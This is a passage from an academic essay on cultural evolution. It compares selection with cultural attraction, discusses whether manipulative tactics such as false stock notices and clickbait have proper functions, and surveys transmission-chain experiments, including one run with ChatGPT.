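Attraction theorists had also argued that people copy too inaccurately for selection to build anything up. Henrich and Boyd's other two models are meant to show that selection can do this even when individuals copy inaccurately. In one of them, people hold one of two ideas, and an observer misidentifies another person's idea one time in five. If each learner had only one teacher, the population would soon be close to an even mixture. But copying is quite accurate for the population as a whole if each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever idea seems more common among them. When everyone holds the same idea, only about 2% of these learners come away with the wrong one.

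This kind of conformity can stabilize only so much. In *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, Acerbi (2025) mentions models of his own in which stable individual tendencies override the forces of social learning. The errors in Henrich and Boyd's model are equally likely in both directions, so they cancel out, unlike errors caused by a shared tendency to misread.

Their remaining model does include a shared tendency. It concerns a skill such as making arrows. All learners try to copy the most skilled person, and most of them do worse. The most common result falls short of the model's skill by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and a few learners do better by luck. The next learners then copy the best of these. If N is the number of learners, the average level of skill changes in each round by:

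−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if there are enough learners for the lucky ones to make up for the general decline. If α is four times β, that takes 31 learners, and if α is eight times β, it takes nearly 1,700. Selection can therefore improve skill even when attraction works against it. Variation among learners' mistakes helps, because it gives the next round something better to copy. This could be how sellers refine a complicated sequence of persuasive pages, if they can tell whose sequence works best. The model is less relevant to a simple stock notice, which a new seller can get right at the first attempt.

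### Stability without copying or selection

*Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) examined the opposite possibility, that attraction could keep a form stable without selection. The model represented cultural items as 100 points in a square, whose two axes could stand for the length and width of an arrowhead. In each round, a new set of points replaced the old one, and each new point started from one old point and landed some distance away.

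The researchers varied where new points start and where they land. For selection, the model picks two old points at random, starts the new point from whichever is nearer the centre of the square, and adds a small error in any direction. For attraction, which they call convergent transformation, the new point starts from any old point at random but tends to land in the direction of the centre, moving up to twice the old point's distance from the centre. They also ran the model with random starting places and small random errors, which amounts to fairly faithful copying without selection.

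Attraction alone brought the points together at the centre and kept them there, and so did selection. Copying without selection did not, however small the errors were. The cluster looked stable from one round to the next, but over thousands of rounds the errors added up and the whole cluster drifted. Faithful copying is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a tradition stable.

A follow-up model combined copying with attraction. The items settled at the centre, and more of them underwent convergent transformation when copying errors were smaller. Accurate copying therefore helped attraction, although it might be expected to interfere with it by holding items wherever they happened to be. Once an item was near the centre, accurate copying kept its successors there, where attraction was most likely to act on them.

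The title *Culture without copying or selection* is a little stronger than the result. In the attraction condition, a point near the centre can move only a very short way, so by the end each new item closely resembles the one it came from. Acerbi and colleagues deny that this is copying, because the amount of change depends on the item's characteristics, whereas copying errors are the same for every item. The distinction is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the last rounds could easily mistake them for faithful transmission. The researchers also placed the attractor in the square themselves. They present the model as a proof of concept, and it does establish that attraction can be enough, but not how often it is enough outside a simulation.

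### Mesoudi's two models

Mesoudi wanted to find out whether selection and what he calls biased transformation, the directional alteration at the core of cultural attraction, would leave different traces. In his model of a single population, each person has a trait valued from 0 to 100, starting at around 10. Newcomers then replace everyone. With probability s, which sets the strength of selection, a newcomer copies the person with the highest value. Otherwise, she copies someone at random. She then alters the copied value by a random amount. A second parameter, β, sets the strength of biased transformation by making upward alterations more likely than downward ones.

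The population reached the top of the scale with either parameter alone, and got there faster as that parameter increased. It also reached the top with both together. The spread of a custom is therefore no evidence that selection spread it. Mesoudi makes this criticism of a study that attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to selection when it had shown only that they became more common. He makes the same criticism of a study that credited biased transformation for the growing number of portraits in which the sitter looks at the viewer, since young painters may instead have preferred to copy painters who already worked that way.

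Mesoudi's other model has three groups of ten people who can adopt different traits. Trait X is easy to think of but brings no benefit. The other traits form three lines, A, B and C, each with five increasingly useful levels that people can reach only in order. Biased transformation leads people back towards X, and selection leads them up the lines. With biased transformation alone, all three groups ended up with X. With selection alone, the groups usually climbed different lines, but when he added a little migration between groups, they all reached the top of the most useful line. With selection and biased transformation together, useful traditions built up for a while and then collapsed back to X.

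From these results and several case studies, Mesoudi suggests that selection matters most where good solutions are beyond what one person could work out, as in modern technology, and biased transformation where people can easily rediscover the favoured form, as in folktales. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, likewise thinks the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture is that some cultural cases resemble the genetic case more closely than others. On Mesoudi's view, the curiosity-gap headline should owe a good deal to attraction, because anyone who has teased a friend with gossip could reinvent it. But his model comparing groups fits such headlines badly in one respect, because its easy trait is useless and its useful traits are hard. If withholding the answer is obvious and also brings in clicks, selection and attraction favour the same form and are much harder to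 tell apart.

### Telling the two apart in real data

The simplest test would be to plot a tactic's share over time. In Mesoudi's single-population model, selection gives an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, while biased transformation gives one that rises steadily from the start until it nears the top. In the headline example, selection's gain per round grows from 13 points to 17 before it shrinks, whereas attraction's gain shrinks from the beginning. Henrich once argued that because most innovations follow S-shaped curves, selection must drive most technological and social change. Mesoudi considers the test unreliable because other researchers have shown that S-shaped curves can arise without selection, for example when people differ in how strongly they transform what they learn. If websites came to depend on advertising gradually, the pressure on writers to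 withhold answers would have started weak and grown, which could easily have given clickbait an S-shaped curve too.

Population size looks like a more promising test. Mesoudi found, as did Acerbi and colleagues, that selection works faster in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually good variant to copy, while the speed of attraction doesn't depend on size. But the headline example gives the same percentages for 100 headlines as for 100,000, even under selection, because there are only two forms and both are already present. The test is better suited to things that people can keep improving, like tools, than to a trick that a headline either uses or doesn't. Large websites also have more readers, so their writers learn faster from their own results, which could produce a link between size and speed even if no one copies anyone.

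Mesoudi also suggests looking for earlier, less effective versions of a form, which would point to selection building it up step by step. His main example is the sound holes of violins. Such versions are good evidence of selection when the final form is too complicated for one person to have devised, but they are weaker evidence for simple tactics, because biased transformation can produce them too. In his own single-population model, biased transformation passes through all the lower values before reaching the highest, and a writer who improves her headlines by trial and error will write worse ones first.

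Attraction theorists have often cited similar customs in different societies as evidence of attraction. In Mesoudi's model, groups also converged on the same trait through selection once they had a little contact, and he lists other possible causes, such as people in similar conditions each copying whatever works best. Any website writer can read any other site, so the use of the same headline formula across sites is poor evidence for either attraction or selection. Similar tactics among sellers who could not have learned from one another would be much better evidence for attraction.

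Acerbi and colleagues also propose testing how closely each new item resembles its source. They started a population far from the centre of the square and followed it inwards. Under selection, the distance between each item and its source was small and stayed about the same throughout. Under attraction, items at first differed greatly from their sources, but the differences shrank rapidly as the population approached the centre. If writers rebuild headlines, then a clumsy or unusual one should change a lot when somebody passes it on, and a typical one hardly at all. This is the best of the tests for a simple tactic, because it directly measures how people change what they pass on. However, researchers must know the source of each item, which they can arrange in an experiment but can almost never learn from published headlines. Mesoudi also thinks that detailed histories and laboratory experiments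 are better evidence than population-level patterns.

### What counts as selection

Some of the disagreement between the two sides is about words. Suppose an editor reads two finished drafts, prefers the curiosity-gap headline and publishes it unchanged. Researchers could agree on exactly what the editor did and still call it different things. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose models from the 1980s are the basis for much of this field, call it content bias, meaning that people adopt one variant over another because of what it is like. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* reports that they have been reluctant to call it cultural selection and prefer "biased transmission". Mesoudi does call it selection, because the editor has changed how common a variant is without changing the variant itself. Claidière and colleagues would count it as a form of attraction.

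Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two other founders of the field, defined cultural selection by how likely a person is to accept a trait in a given period. Lewens notes that theorists may attribute cultural fitness to tools and behaviour, to ideas in people's heads, or to the people others learn from. He sees no need to choose one correct definition as long as authors say which they are using. Acerbi, who has worked with both sides, thinks many selectionists want to know what makes humans special, while attraction theorists tend to ask why some cultural traits succeed.

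Henrich and Boyd's exchange with Claidière and Sperber is about where a population ends up, and renaming the processes would not change the answer. Nor would it change whether a tactic has a selected function. The editor kept one headline over another, whether we call that selection or biased transmission. But if she chose it because it amused her and never thought about readers, she kept it because of its effect on editors rather than readers.

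## Whether a tactic can have a function without having been selected

An editor who publishes a headline because it amuses her has at least chosen it over another, but a writer who thinks up the same headline unaided has not. If functions require selection, the writer's headline can't have the function of misleading readers. Although Sperber's theory is the source of this difficulty, he and Origgi defended a notion of cultural function that mentions neither copying nor rivals in their 2000 paper, *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*.

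### Direct and derived functions

Origgi and Sperber took their framework from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* treats body parts, tools and words in the same way. Millikan calls what a thing is for its proper function. This can differ both from what the thing actually does and from what its present owner wants it for. An item has F as its direct proper function if it meets these conditions:

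- It began as a "reproduction" of some earlier item or items.
- Those earlier items really did F, partly because of the properties that reproduction passed on to the new one.
- The new item exists because they did F.

On this definition too, the function of a heart is to pump blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, because it has the same ancestry as a healthy one. This is why we can say it is failing, and not just that it doesn't pump. Similarly, a stock notice that hurries nobody could still have the function of hurrying buyers, provided earlier notices hurried buyers and it exists because they did.

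Something can have a function without being copied from anything that had that function before. A chameleon's skin contains a device for arranging pigment, whose direct proper function is to hide the animal by producing patterns that match the background. On a very unusual background, it may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed. This pattern isn't a copy of an earlier one, so it has no direct proper function, but Millikan gives it a derived one because producing matching patterns is how the device normally performs its own function. Every chameleon's pattern shares the general derived function of making the animal hard to see. This pattern also has the more specific function of hiding this chameleon on this surface, which may happen only once in the history of the species.

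Origgi and Sperber apply the idea to speech. A speaker who uses a word for her own purpose gives that use a derived function, which may differ from the word's usual one. By the same reasoning, the first seller to post a false stock notice gave it the function of hurrying buyers, because that was her purpose. This reasoning doesn't cover a young reporter who follows the usual headline style without intending to mislead. If his headline has the function of misleading people, that function must be direct, and whether it has such a function depends on what counts as a reproduction.

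### Producing a thing again without copying it

Origgi and Sperber point out that "reproduction" can mean either copying something or producing it again. A factory that makes a thousand cups from one mould doesn't copy each cup from the one before.

Their main example is language. As Noam Chomsky observed, most sentences occur at most once, so two children in the same town hear largely different sets of sentences. The children use these sentences as evidence and arrive at much the same grammar, which Origgi and Sperber attribute to an evolved language faculty that guides all children in the same way. If children learned by copying what they heard, they would end up speaking different languages. Children also settle on the same meaning for a word after hearing it in different situations, sometimes from people using it loosely or as a metaphor.

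Origgi and Sperber therefore define an item's direct cultural function as the effect of earlier items of the same type that caused people to keep producing that type. People have kept making hammers because they drive nails well, so a hammer has the function of driving nails even if its owner uses it as a paperweight. It doesn't matter whether a toolmaker copied an older hammer or worked out the design by looking at a nail, or whether hammers displaced some other tool. Sperber can thus reject selection as the general explanation of culture and still hold that cultural items have functions.

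One item can have several functions with different histories. Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, writes that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time. A seedless grape is puzzling because it can't spread seeds as other fruits do, yet growers propagate the vine because people like to eat the grapes.

A stock notice also has a chain of effects. Buyers who see it believe that stock is low and hurry, which raises sales, so shops keep it. Origgi and Sperber criticise writers who explain the language faculty by its remote benefits, such as seduction or better planning. That is like explaining wings by the advantages of escaping from predators without mentioning flight. In the stock notice, if the belief is false, misleading buyers corresponds to flight, because the later effects depend on it. So a seller can't show that his notice isn't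 for misleading people by saying that it is for raising sales.

But honest notices raise sales in the same way, except that the belief they create is true. If we treat true and false notices as a single type, its function is to hurry buyers by making them believe that stock is low, not to mislead them. The false notice has the function of misleading only if it is a separate type, with its own reasons for persisting. One plausible reason is that a shop with a full warehouse can display a false notice all year, whereas it could display an honest one only in the last few days before the shoes ran out.

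Misleading people today isn't enough to give a notice that function. Bahna (2024) warned researchers in cultural evolution that evidence of the role a trait plays in a system is not evidence that the trait was selected for that role. He added that people who look only for functions tend to overlook survivorship bias. Someone who studies only the sales tricks still in use will miss those that worked just as well but disappeared. The warning also applies to Origgi and Sperber's wider notion of function, which doesn't require a history of selection but does require that the effect of earlier items helped cause the later ones.

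### The copying objection

Millikan's notion of reproduction is narrower than the one Origgi and Sperber use. In her 1984 book, one thing reproduces another in some respect only if the later thing would have been different had the earlier thing been different in that respect. A photocopy of a letter passes this test, because if a word in the letter had been different, the word on the copy would have been different too.

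A strong attractor removes this dependence. Suppose Pierre learned to make beef stew from Christine, who used too much salt, but his own stew is mild and would have tasted the same if she had used none. Then its saltiness doesn't reproduce hers. Similarly, if a seller who glances at a rival's notice would have written "only two left" whether it read "nearly gone" or "seven remaining", his wording doesn't reproduce the rival's. The more strongly people's minds lead them to one form, the less their versions depend on what they saw. So Millikan's definition is least likely to apply where attraction is strongest.

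The requirement also affects which things count as the same type. Millikan treats species and car models as historical kinds, whose members are alike because they came from one another or from the same models, in the same historical surroundings. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, discusses her example of the 1969 Plymouth Valiant and adds that an exactly similar car designed independently by Brazilian engineers would not be a Valiant. By this standard, two writers who independently invent the curiosity-gap headline have started two similar-looking kinds of headline, and the success of one kind couldn't give the other a function. But Matthen doubts that the car tells us much even about species, and it seems a poor guide to tactics, because a brand belongs to a particular company, while we can recognise a false stock notice without asking where the seller got the idea.

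One could defend Origgi and Sperber by pointing out that Millikan's theory also has to allow for things that aren't copies of one another. A child's heart is not a copy of her mother's, since a surgeon's repair to the mother's heart will not appear in the child's. Cells copy the genes, and Millikan extends function to what the genes produce if producing it is part of what they are for. The language faculty fits this pattern well. People inherit it, and part of its function is to supply their minds with the words of whatever language they hear, so those mental words can have functions without anyone having copied them. But people have no evolved faculty for writing stock notices. They write them using general intelligence and an understanding of other people, which they also use for many other purposes. The language faculty is the best example of function without copying, but it supports the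 claim that sales tricks have functions less than it seems to.

A better defence is that copying matters in Millikan's definition because it lets past success affect the present, and in culture this can happen without copying. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the copying of genes gave those offspring similar hearts. A seller, by contrast, might notice that a rival's shoes sold out after a stock notice went up, and post one too. He might have used the same words whatever the rival's notice said, but he wouldn't have posted anything if the shoes hadn't sold. Cultural function in Origgi and Sperber's sense requires a new item to depend on the *success* of earlier ones. That dependence can survive even when a strong attractor removes the dependence on their *form* that copying in Millikan's sense requires.

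So the objection shows that Origgi and Sperber have changed Millikan's theory, which they admit when they call their account of language "not exactly Millikan's own", but it doesn't show that the change is a mistake. Millikan's later wording is also more accommodating. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* (Matczak 2022) quotes her 2017 definition of a thing's proper function as what it has been "selected or retained for" in the development of the species, the individual or the culture. An individual can retain a habit without copying it from anyone. But the definition still refers to the thing's ancestors, so Millikan had not given up the idea of a lineage.

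Dependence on form can also vary between parts of a tactic. According to Matczak, Millikan calls a pattern conventional if people reproduce it and it spreads partly because of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. The headline opening "You won't believe" looks conventional in this sense, but a writer could easily think of withholding the answer without any precedent. By Millikan's strict test, a headline may therefore reproduce the wording of earlier ones but not their basic trick.

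### Whether a function requires rivals

Origgi and Sperber's definition allows something to have a function even if it never had a competitor. Many philosophers require more. Karen Neander required natural selection for biological functions. Justin Garson's generalised selected effects theory counts an effect as a function if it helped an item to be reproduced or retained more than others in a population, so it also covers things that don't reproduce, such as connections between brain cells. Retention is important for sales tricks because a seller's habit can outlast her other habits without being copied. But Neander and Garson both require that something else did less well.

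*Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton 2020) applies the selection view to manufactured things. People make varied artifacts, find that some meet their needs better than others, and copy those. The table fork arose this way, perhaps because knives were bad at holding meat still for carving. Early forks had two widely spaced prongs, and later ones had three and then four, which were better for carrying food to the mouth. Eaton denies that the maker's intentions give an artifact its function, because a plan can't be transferred into a lump of metal and because some useful things were made by accident. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. Somebody noticed what it could do, and people made more of it for that reason.

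Manipulative tactics could also begin by accident. Suppose a software fault leaves a shop's stock counter stuck at two, though nobody meant to mislead buyers. If the owner notices that sales have risen and leaves the fault alone, she is keeping the false count because of its effect on buyers, and on Eaton's view it has begun to acquire a function. We would miss this if we considered only why the programmer wrote the code.

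The requirement of rivals is harder to defend. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga thinks that his umbrella would have the same function even if no other type had ever existed. He points out, citing Sperber among others, that people often reproduce a thing because it benefits them, whether or not anything else does the job better. A selectionist could reply that going without an umbrella is also a rival, which umbrellas beat by keeping people dry. But then nearly everything that people keep for its effects has beaten a rival, and the selection view hardly differs from Origgi and Sperber's. If going without doesn't count as a rival, the only type of umbrella ever made would have no function, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Beth Preston goes further in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, arguing that selection picks out the wrong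 functions even in biology. Preston also finds no cultural counterpart to biological fitness, and recommends studying how people reproduce and use things.

Artiga's own theory combines history with intention. An artifact clearly has a function when it meets two conditions. People have reproduced the type partly because of the effect, and somebody with control over the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for that effect. Meeting one condition is probably enough for a marginal function. A hammer meets both. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity without anybody intending or recognising this, and if people keep making totem poles because of that effect, the pole has that function through reproduction alone. An amulet against the evil eye has its function through intention alone, since it has never protected anyone. The control condition excludes idle thoughts,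 so a person with no control over the Eiffel Tower can't make it a bird's nest by deciding that it is one.

This theory distinguishes some cases that the selection view treats alike. A false stock notice is as clear a case as the hammer if a seller posts it to hurry people and such notices persist because they hurry people. A newspaper's house style is more like the totem pole if it survives because it brings clicks, although no current reporter thinks of it that way. Another of Artiga's examples, taken from Preston, is the bug zapper. People buy bug zappers to reduce the number of mosquitoes around them, but some evidence suggests that they don't, and they may even increase it. If Molina and her co-authors' result held generally and clickbait aroused no more curiosity than other headlines, the curiosity-gap headline would resemble the bug zapper. Its writers would intend it to arouse curiosity,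 but that effect couldn't be the reason it spread.

*Design Without Designer?* contrasts hearts, whose function comes from their history, with vaccines, which people deliberately design to prevent disease. It argues that a common defence of Darwinian theories of culture, that intentions are compatible with Darwinism, leaves the problem unsolved. It suggests combining history and intention by placing historical functions and deliberate purposes at separate levels of explanation. For a stock notice, one natural choice of levels would be the single shop and the whole market. A seller's purpose explains why his shop has a notice, and the success of notices in many shops may explain why so many sellers post them. These explanations can differ, since he may have put his up only to make his site look like those of the big retailers.

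Schulz, in *Presentist Social Functionalism*, argues that we can say what social institutions are for without referring to their past or to reproduction. He looks at how their features help them survive or multiply in the current environment. This avoids the copying objection and may suit someone who wants to know what holds an institution together now. It is less useful for deciding whether a tactic manipulates people by its function, because that depends on why the tactic is there.

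### Four ways a stock notice can persist

Whether attraction removes a tactic's function depends on how the tactic's success is connected to its continued use. Suppose many shoe shops display "only two left" when they have plenty in stock. This could have come about in at least four ways.

In this case, sellers want something urgent to put beside the price, and the wording of the notice comes easily to mind. They never look at the sales figures and would keep posting the notice even if it hurried nobody. It may in fact hurry many people, but no notice exists because an earlier one worked, so neither Origgi and Sperber's definition nor any selection view gives it the function of misleading buyers.

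**Each seller thinks of the notice herself and keeps it because it works.** She sees her sales rise and posts it again with the next shoe. On Origgi and Sperber's account, the notice has a function because her earlier notices misled buyers, which led her to post the later ones. On Millikan's 1984 account, a seller's notice next month may reproduce her own from this month, but it doesn't reproduce another seller's, so the same function arises separately in each shop. On Garson's theory, the notice clearly has a function if she dropped something else in its favour, such as a banner about free delivery. If she never tried anything else, the answer again depends on whether having no notice counts as a rival.

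A seller sees a competitor's shoes sell out because of a notice, and writes his own notice from a vague memory of it. The success of the earlier notice caused the later one, which is all that Origgi and Sperber require. On the strict copying account, his notice reproduces only the features that would have been different if the competitor's notice had been different. He may also have seen other tricks fail and ignored them. If so, he selected a trick and then reconstructed its details, which involved both selection and attraction.

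Sellers look for the notices that sell the most shoes and copy their wording. The notice then has a function on every view that bases function on past success. Sellers can give it that function without understanding what they are doing, since people often follow conventions without fully knowing their purpose, according to Matczak's account of Millikan.

| How the notice persists | Past success caused further use (Origgi and Sperber) | Copying also required (Millikan in 1984) | Success over rivals required (Eaton, Garson) |
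|---|---|---|---|
| Comes easily to mind, success idle | No function | No function | No function |
| Each seller discovers it and keeps what works | Function | Function within each shop | Function if the seller dropped something else |
| Sellers see it work and rebuild it | Function | Function only for features that depend on the model | Function if sellers passed over other tricks |
| Sellers copy the versions that work | Function | Function | Function |

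On a theory based purely on intention, the answer is the same in all four situations, because it depends only on whether sellers mean to mislead people. On Artiga's theory, therefore, even the notice with idle success has a marginal function, as long as the sellers who post it hope to deceive. If they have no such hope and just used the words that came to mind, the notice has no function on his theory either.

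Idle success is a stricter condition than independent invention. A seller who has never seen a stock notice on a website may still expect one to hurry people, because she has watched customers rush for the last loaf when a baker announced it. The past success of spoken announcements then influenced her, though that of website notices did not. Whether this gives her notice a function depends on how broadly we define the type. If the earlier announcements were true, they can only have given her notice the function of hurrying people, not that of misleading them. To find out whether success was idle, we would have to know whether she would have written the notice if nothing like it had ever worked on anyone.

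If we accept Origgi and Sperber's notion of function, the argument from attraction holds only where a tactic's success plays no part in its spread. If we say that function requires selection, the argument may also hold where sellers discovered or rebuilt the notice without preferring it to anything else. We need evidence about how sellers and writers came by their tactics to tell which description fits them.

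### How much selection is enough

Attraction and selection will often operate together, so it matters how much selection a tactic needs before it has a selected function. Suppose that writers turn one plain headline in six into a curiosity-gap headline, and turn one curiosity-gap headline in six back into a plain one by restoring the answer. If they copy both kinds equally often, half of all headlines will eventually be curiosity-gap headlines. If they copy curiosity-gap headlines twice as often because these bring in more clicks, the share settles at about 73%. Selection accounts for the increase, so the clicks partly explain why the formula is so common. If writers copied curiosity-gap headlines only 10% more often, the share would be about 55%, and the clicks would explain much less.

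The headline has a selected function in both versions, so even a little selection defeats the argument from attraction. But suppose writers never put the answer back. The curiosity gap then takes over completely with or without selection, and the extra copying only makes this happen sooner. The headline would still have a selected function, but it would be misleading to give that function as the main reason the headline is so common.

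Selection also explains proportions better than it explains individual cases. Matthen discusses this distinction, which the philosopher Elliott Sober made, using tigers as the example. If prey easily spotted tigers without stripes, and those tigers starved, selection explains why most tigers now have stripes. It arguably doesn't explain why a tiger called Benji has them, because he got his from his parents and would have had them whatever happened to other tigers. In the same way, the preference for clicks may explain why 73% of headlines leave out the answer without explaining why a particular reporter left it out of his. Eaton holds that functions belong primarily to types, and that a single item has a function only because it belongs to a type. If that is right, an innocent reporter's headline can have the function of misleading readers even though he rebuilt the formula for his own reasons,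 as long as other people kept it because it misled.

Selection can also come late in a trait's history. Eaton quotes Millikan as requiring only that the traits were "selected at some point in this history", and gives the example of Basset Hounds. Breeders originally gave the dogs long ears because these helped to trap scent when tracking small game. Few owners in the United States hunt with them now, but breeders preserve the ears because people find them cute, so the same ears have a new function. The function of a stock notice could have changed in a similar way. Shops might have first displayed true figures to help customers plan, then kept the display because it hurried people, and finally stopped checking the figures against their stock. A tactic that first spread through attraction alone could also acquire a function years later, once its users noticed what it did and kept it for that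 reason.

A tactic with no function can still do harm. A buyer who hurries to pay for shoes she didn't need loses the same money whether the seller tested the notice for months or wrote the first thing that came into his head. On Cardiff University's definition, the untested notice might be no more manipulative than the stranger whose looks made Daniel want a drink, but Daniel's craving was still real. The lack of a function also doesn't excuse a seller who knows that his warehouse is full.

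## Experiments in which people and language models pass on messages

Whether a tactic has a function can depend on what its users did with the examples they had seen. In an experiment, researchers can give each participant one text and compare it with the version the participant passes on.

### How a transmission chain works

Most of these experiments use the transmission chain, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. It works like the game of telephone. One participant reads a short story and then writes it down from memory. The next participant reads only that version and does the same, and so on. Researchers run many chains from the same story and look at what people lose, keep and change. People in one chain have no contact with people in another, so if the chains change the story in the same way, the cause is probably something the participants have in common.

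A chain like this can show transformation but usually not selection. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, points out that participants choose neither what they receive nor what they pass on. Each story is passed on exactly once, even if its reader would normally have ignored it or told ten friends. This makes the covariance term in the Price equation zero, so any change must come from alteration. Mesoudi therefore objects when researchers conclude, because a form prevails in a chain, that transformation is the main force in real culture, since their experiment excluded selection.

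The usual way of scoring a chain makes it harder to tell selection from transformation. Researchers list the details of the original story and count how many survive. Suppose a participant remembers the unpleasant details and forgets the pleasant ones. She has altered the story, but if we treat each detail as a separate item, she has kept some items and dropped others, which looks like selection. Chains in which people add something that wasn't in the original are better evidence of transformation.

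### From an accidental cut to bloodletting

Doctors in the West bled their patients for centuries. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, considered three possible reasons: that the treatment worked, that respected ancient physicians defended it, or that something about the human mind makes it attractive. They first looked at eHRAF, a database of anthropologists' reports, and found that many unrelated cultures practise bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways. The prestige of Western physicians can't explain why people outside their influence took it up, and the treatment is unlikely to have worked for so many different complaints.

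The researchers then ran transmission chains in the United States, some beginning with a story about bloodletting and others with an equivalent story about another therapy. The stories about bloodletting lasted longer. In a further experiment, the original story described an accidental cut and no treatment, and participants sometimes turned it into a story about bloodletting.

The chains that began with an accidental cut are more informative. Nobody in them started with a bloodletting story, so there was none for selection to favour. A manipulative tactic could presumably begin in the same way, if people passing on a plain statement about stock levels tended to turn it into a warning to hurry.

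Americans, however, may already know about bloodletting from history lessons and films, so some participants may have recognised a familiar story rather than invented one. Mesoudi thinks researchers should repeat such experiments in as many of the societies where the practice occurs as possible, because a tendency found only in some places would not explain well a practice found in many. People might also remember a story about bloodletting well without ever adopting the practice.

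### Disgust and three chances to succeed

In *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, Eriksson and Coultas (2014) studied selection as well as memory by dividing transmission into three phases: choosing what to receive, remembering it, and choosing what to pass on. They used urban legends, which Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) had studied in *Emotional Selection in Memes*. That earlier paper found that legends with more disgusting elements appeared more widely on websites that collect such stories, but it left open whether they spread because people looked for them, remembered them or liked telling them.

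Eriksson and Coultas tested whether disgust affects which legends people choose to read, which they remember, and which they pass on. Participants choosing a legend to read from a set of headlines tended to pick the more disgusting ones. In a chain based on recall, the more disgusting versions survived better. Participants were also more likely to choose disgusting stories to pass on. A preference for disgusting legends when choosing what to read or pass on would help them spread even if everyone had a perfect memory.

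Mesoudi cites this study by Eriksson and Coultas as a demonstration that transformation and selection can both spread disgusting material. Eriksson and Coultas, however, say that cultural selection can operate in all three phases, so they also count remembering one story better than another as selection. The two phases in which people make choices provide evidence of selection under either definition, but whether the study also provides evidence of transformation depends on how we describe what happens in memory.

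The advantage of disgust is less general than it first seemed. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (2016), Eriksson, Coultas and Mícheál de Barra did not find the recall advantage in an Indian sample. American participants again preferred to share disgusting stories, but Indian participants preferred happy and surprising ones. Disgust may also matter mainly because it is arousing. In *Chicken Tumours and a Fishy Revenge*, 120 participants in chains of three recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than mild ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

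Content that does well in one phase of transmission may not do well in another. *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) compared legends about social relationships with legends about survival. In recall chains with 60 participants, social information did better. It had no advantage when people ranked headlines by how much they wanted to read the story, or stories by how much they wanted to pass them on. Recall chains may therefore be a poor guide to clickbait, because a headline has to succeed in the first phase, when a reader decides whether to open the story, and the publisher doesn't need her to remember the headline afterwards.

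### Retelling a story and sharing it

The evidence for an advantage in transmission is stronger for negative content than for disgust. Bebbington and colleagues used a story about a girl flying to Australia, with good, bad and ambiguous events. According to Stubbersfield, the bad events survived the chains better than the good ones, and participants tended to make the ambiguous events bad. For example, a man who took an old woman's bag, and might have been helping her, became a thief. This second result is transformation in the strict sense, because participants added something to the story.

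People who share a story online don't have to remember it, or even understand it. To find out whether this matters, Acerbi used the same stories in two experiments in *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022). Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In the negative version of one story, a woman hits an $8 million jackpot, but the casino says the machine malfunctioned and she never gets the money. The disgusting version of another traces a hospital outbreak to contaminated faeces in the toilets, while the neutral version says only that the disease can spread by touch. One version of a third story contains a threat.

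In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in chains of three. There were 120 chains for each type of content, half of them starting from the neutral version. Participants passed on more of the story when it contained the negative detail or the threat, but disgust made no reliable difference. In the second experiment, 1,200 people read the stories and said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site like Reddit or with friends. Only the negative detail made people more willing to share a story, and it did so in both settings. The threat made no reliable difference, and disgust made people slightly less willing to share in the anonymous setting.

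Acerbi suggests that preferences for particular content may be stronger when people retell a story than when they share it. That would be surprising, since people often blame sharing for the spread of sensational material. But the evidence is weak. Threatening content slightly increased anonymous sharing in his sample, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the experiment may have missed a real effect. The experiment also tested each type of content with only one story. Acerbi notes that both versions of the hospital story involve infection, which may have made the neutral one nearly as gripping. And participants only said what they would share and didn't actually share anything. Even so, they were willing to share only 27% of the stories anonymously and 18% with friends, so most of the stories would have gone no further, whereas in a transmission chain every story is passed on.

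A chain can also allow selection but not transformation. Stubbersfield describes an experiment by Blaine and Boyer in which participants chose which items to give to the next person, without having to memorise anything. They chose threats more often than positive, neutral or other negative items. Because no one could reword the items, this result reflects only what people chose to pass on. It conflicts with Acerbi's finding for threats, and with a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people were less likely to pass on threats than positive content.

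The audience may explain part of the disagreement. In the van Leeuwen study, people preferred to tell strangers positive stories and kept negative ones for friends. Fay and colleagues found that the preference for negative content disappeared when the receiver was present, which they attributed to the wish to make a good impression. Lyons and Kashima found that people made stories fit stereotypes when communicating them to someone, but not when only recalling them. These results matter for manipulative tactics because a seller always has an audience in mind. A chain in which people only try to remember the message doesn't capture how writers adapt their words to a reader.

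### Chains of language models

Researchers can also build a chain from a language model by feeding its output back to it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, did this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and material from five earlier experiments on people. They asked it to shorten each story, then to shorten its own summary, then to shorten the new summary. They ran five chains per experiment.

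Like the human participants, ChatGPT kept more negative events than positive ones in its summaries, more social information than other information, and more details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that didn't. In the story about the flight to Australia, it too mostly made the ambiguous events bad. But ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people had at first better remembered the details that contradicted stereotypes, and favoured the stereotypical ones only over the whole chain.

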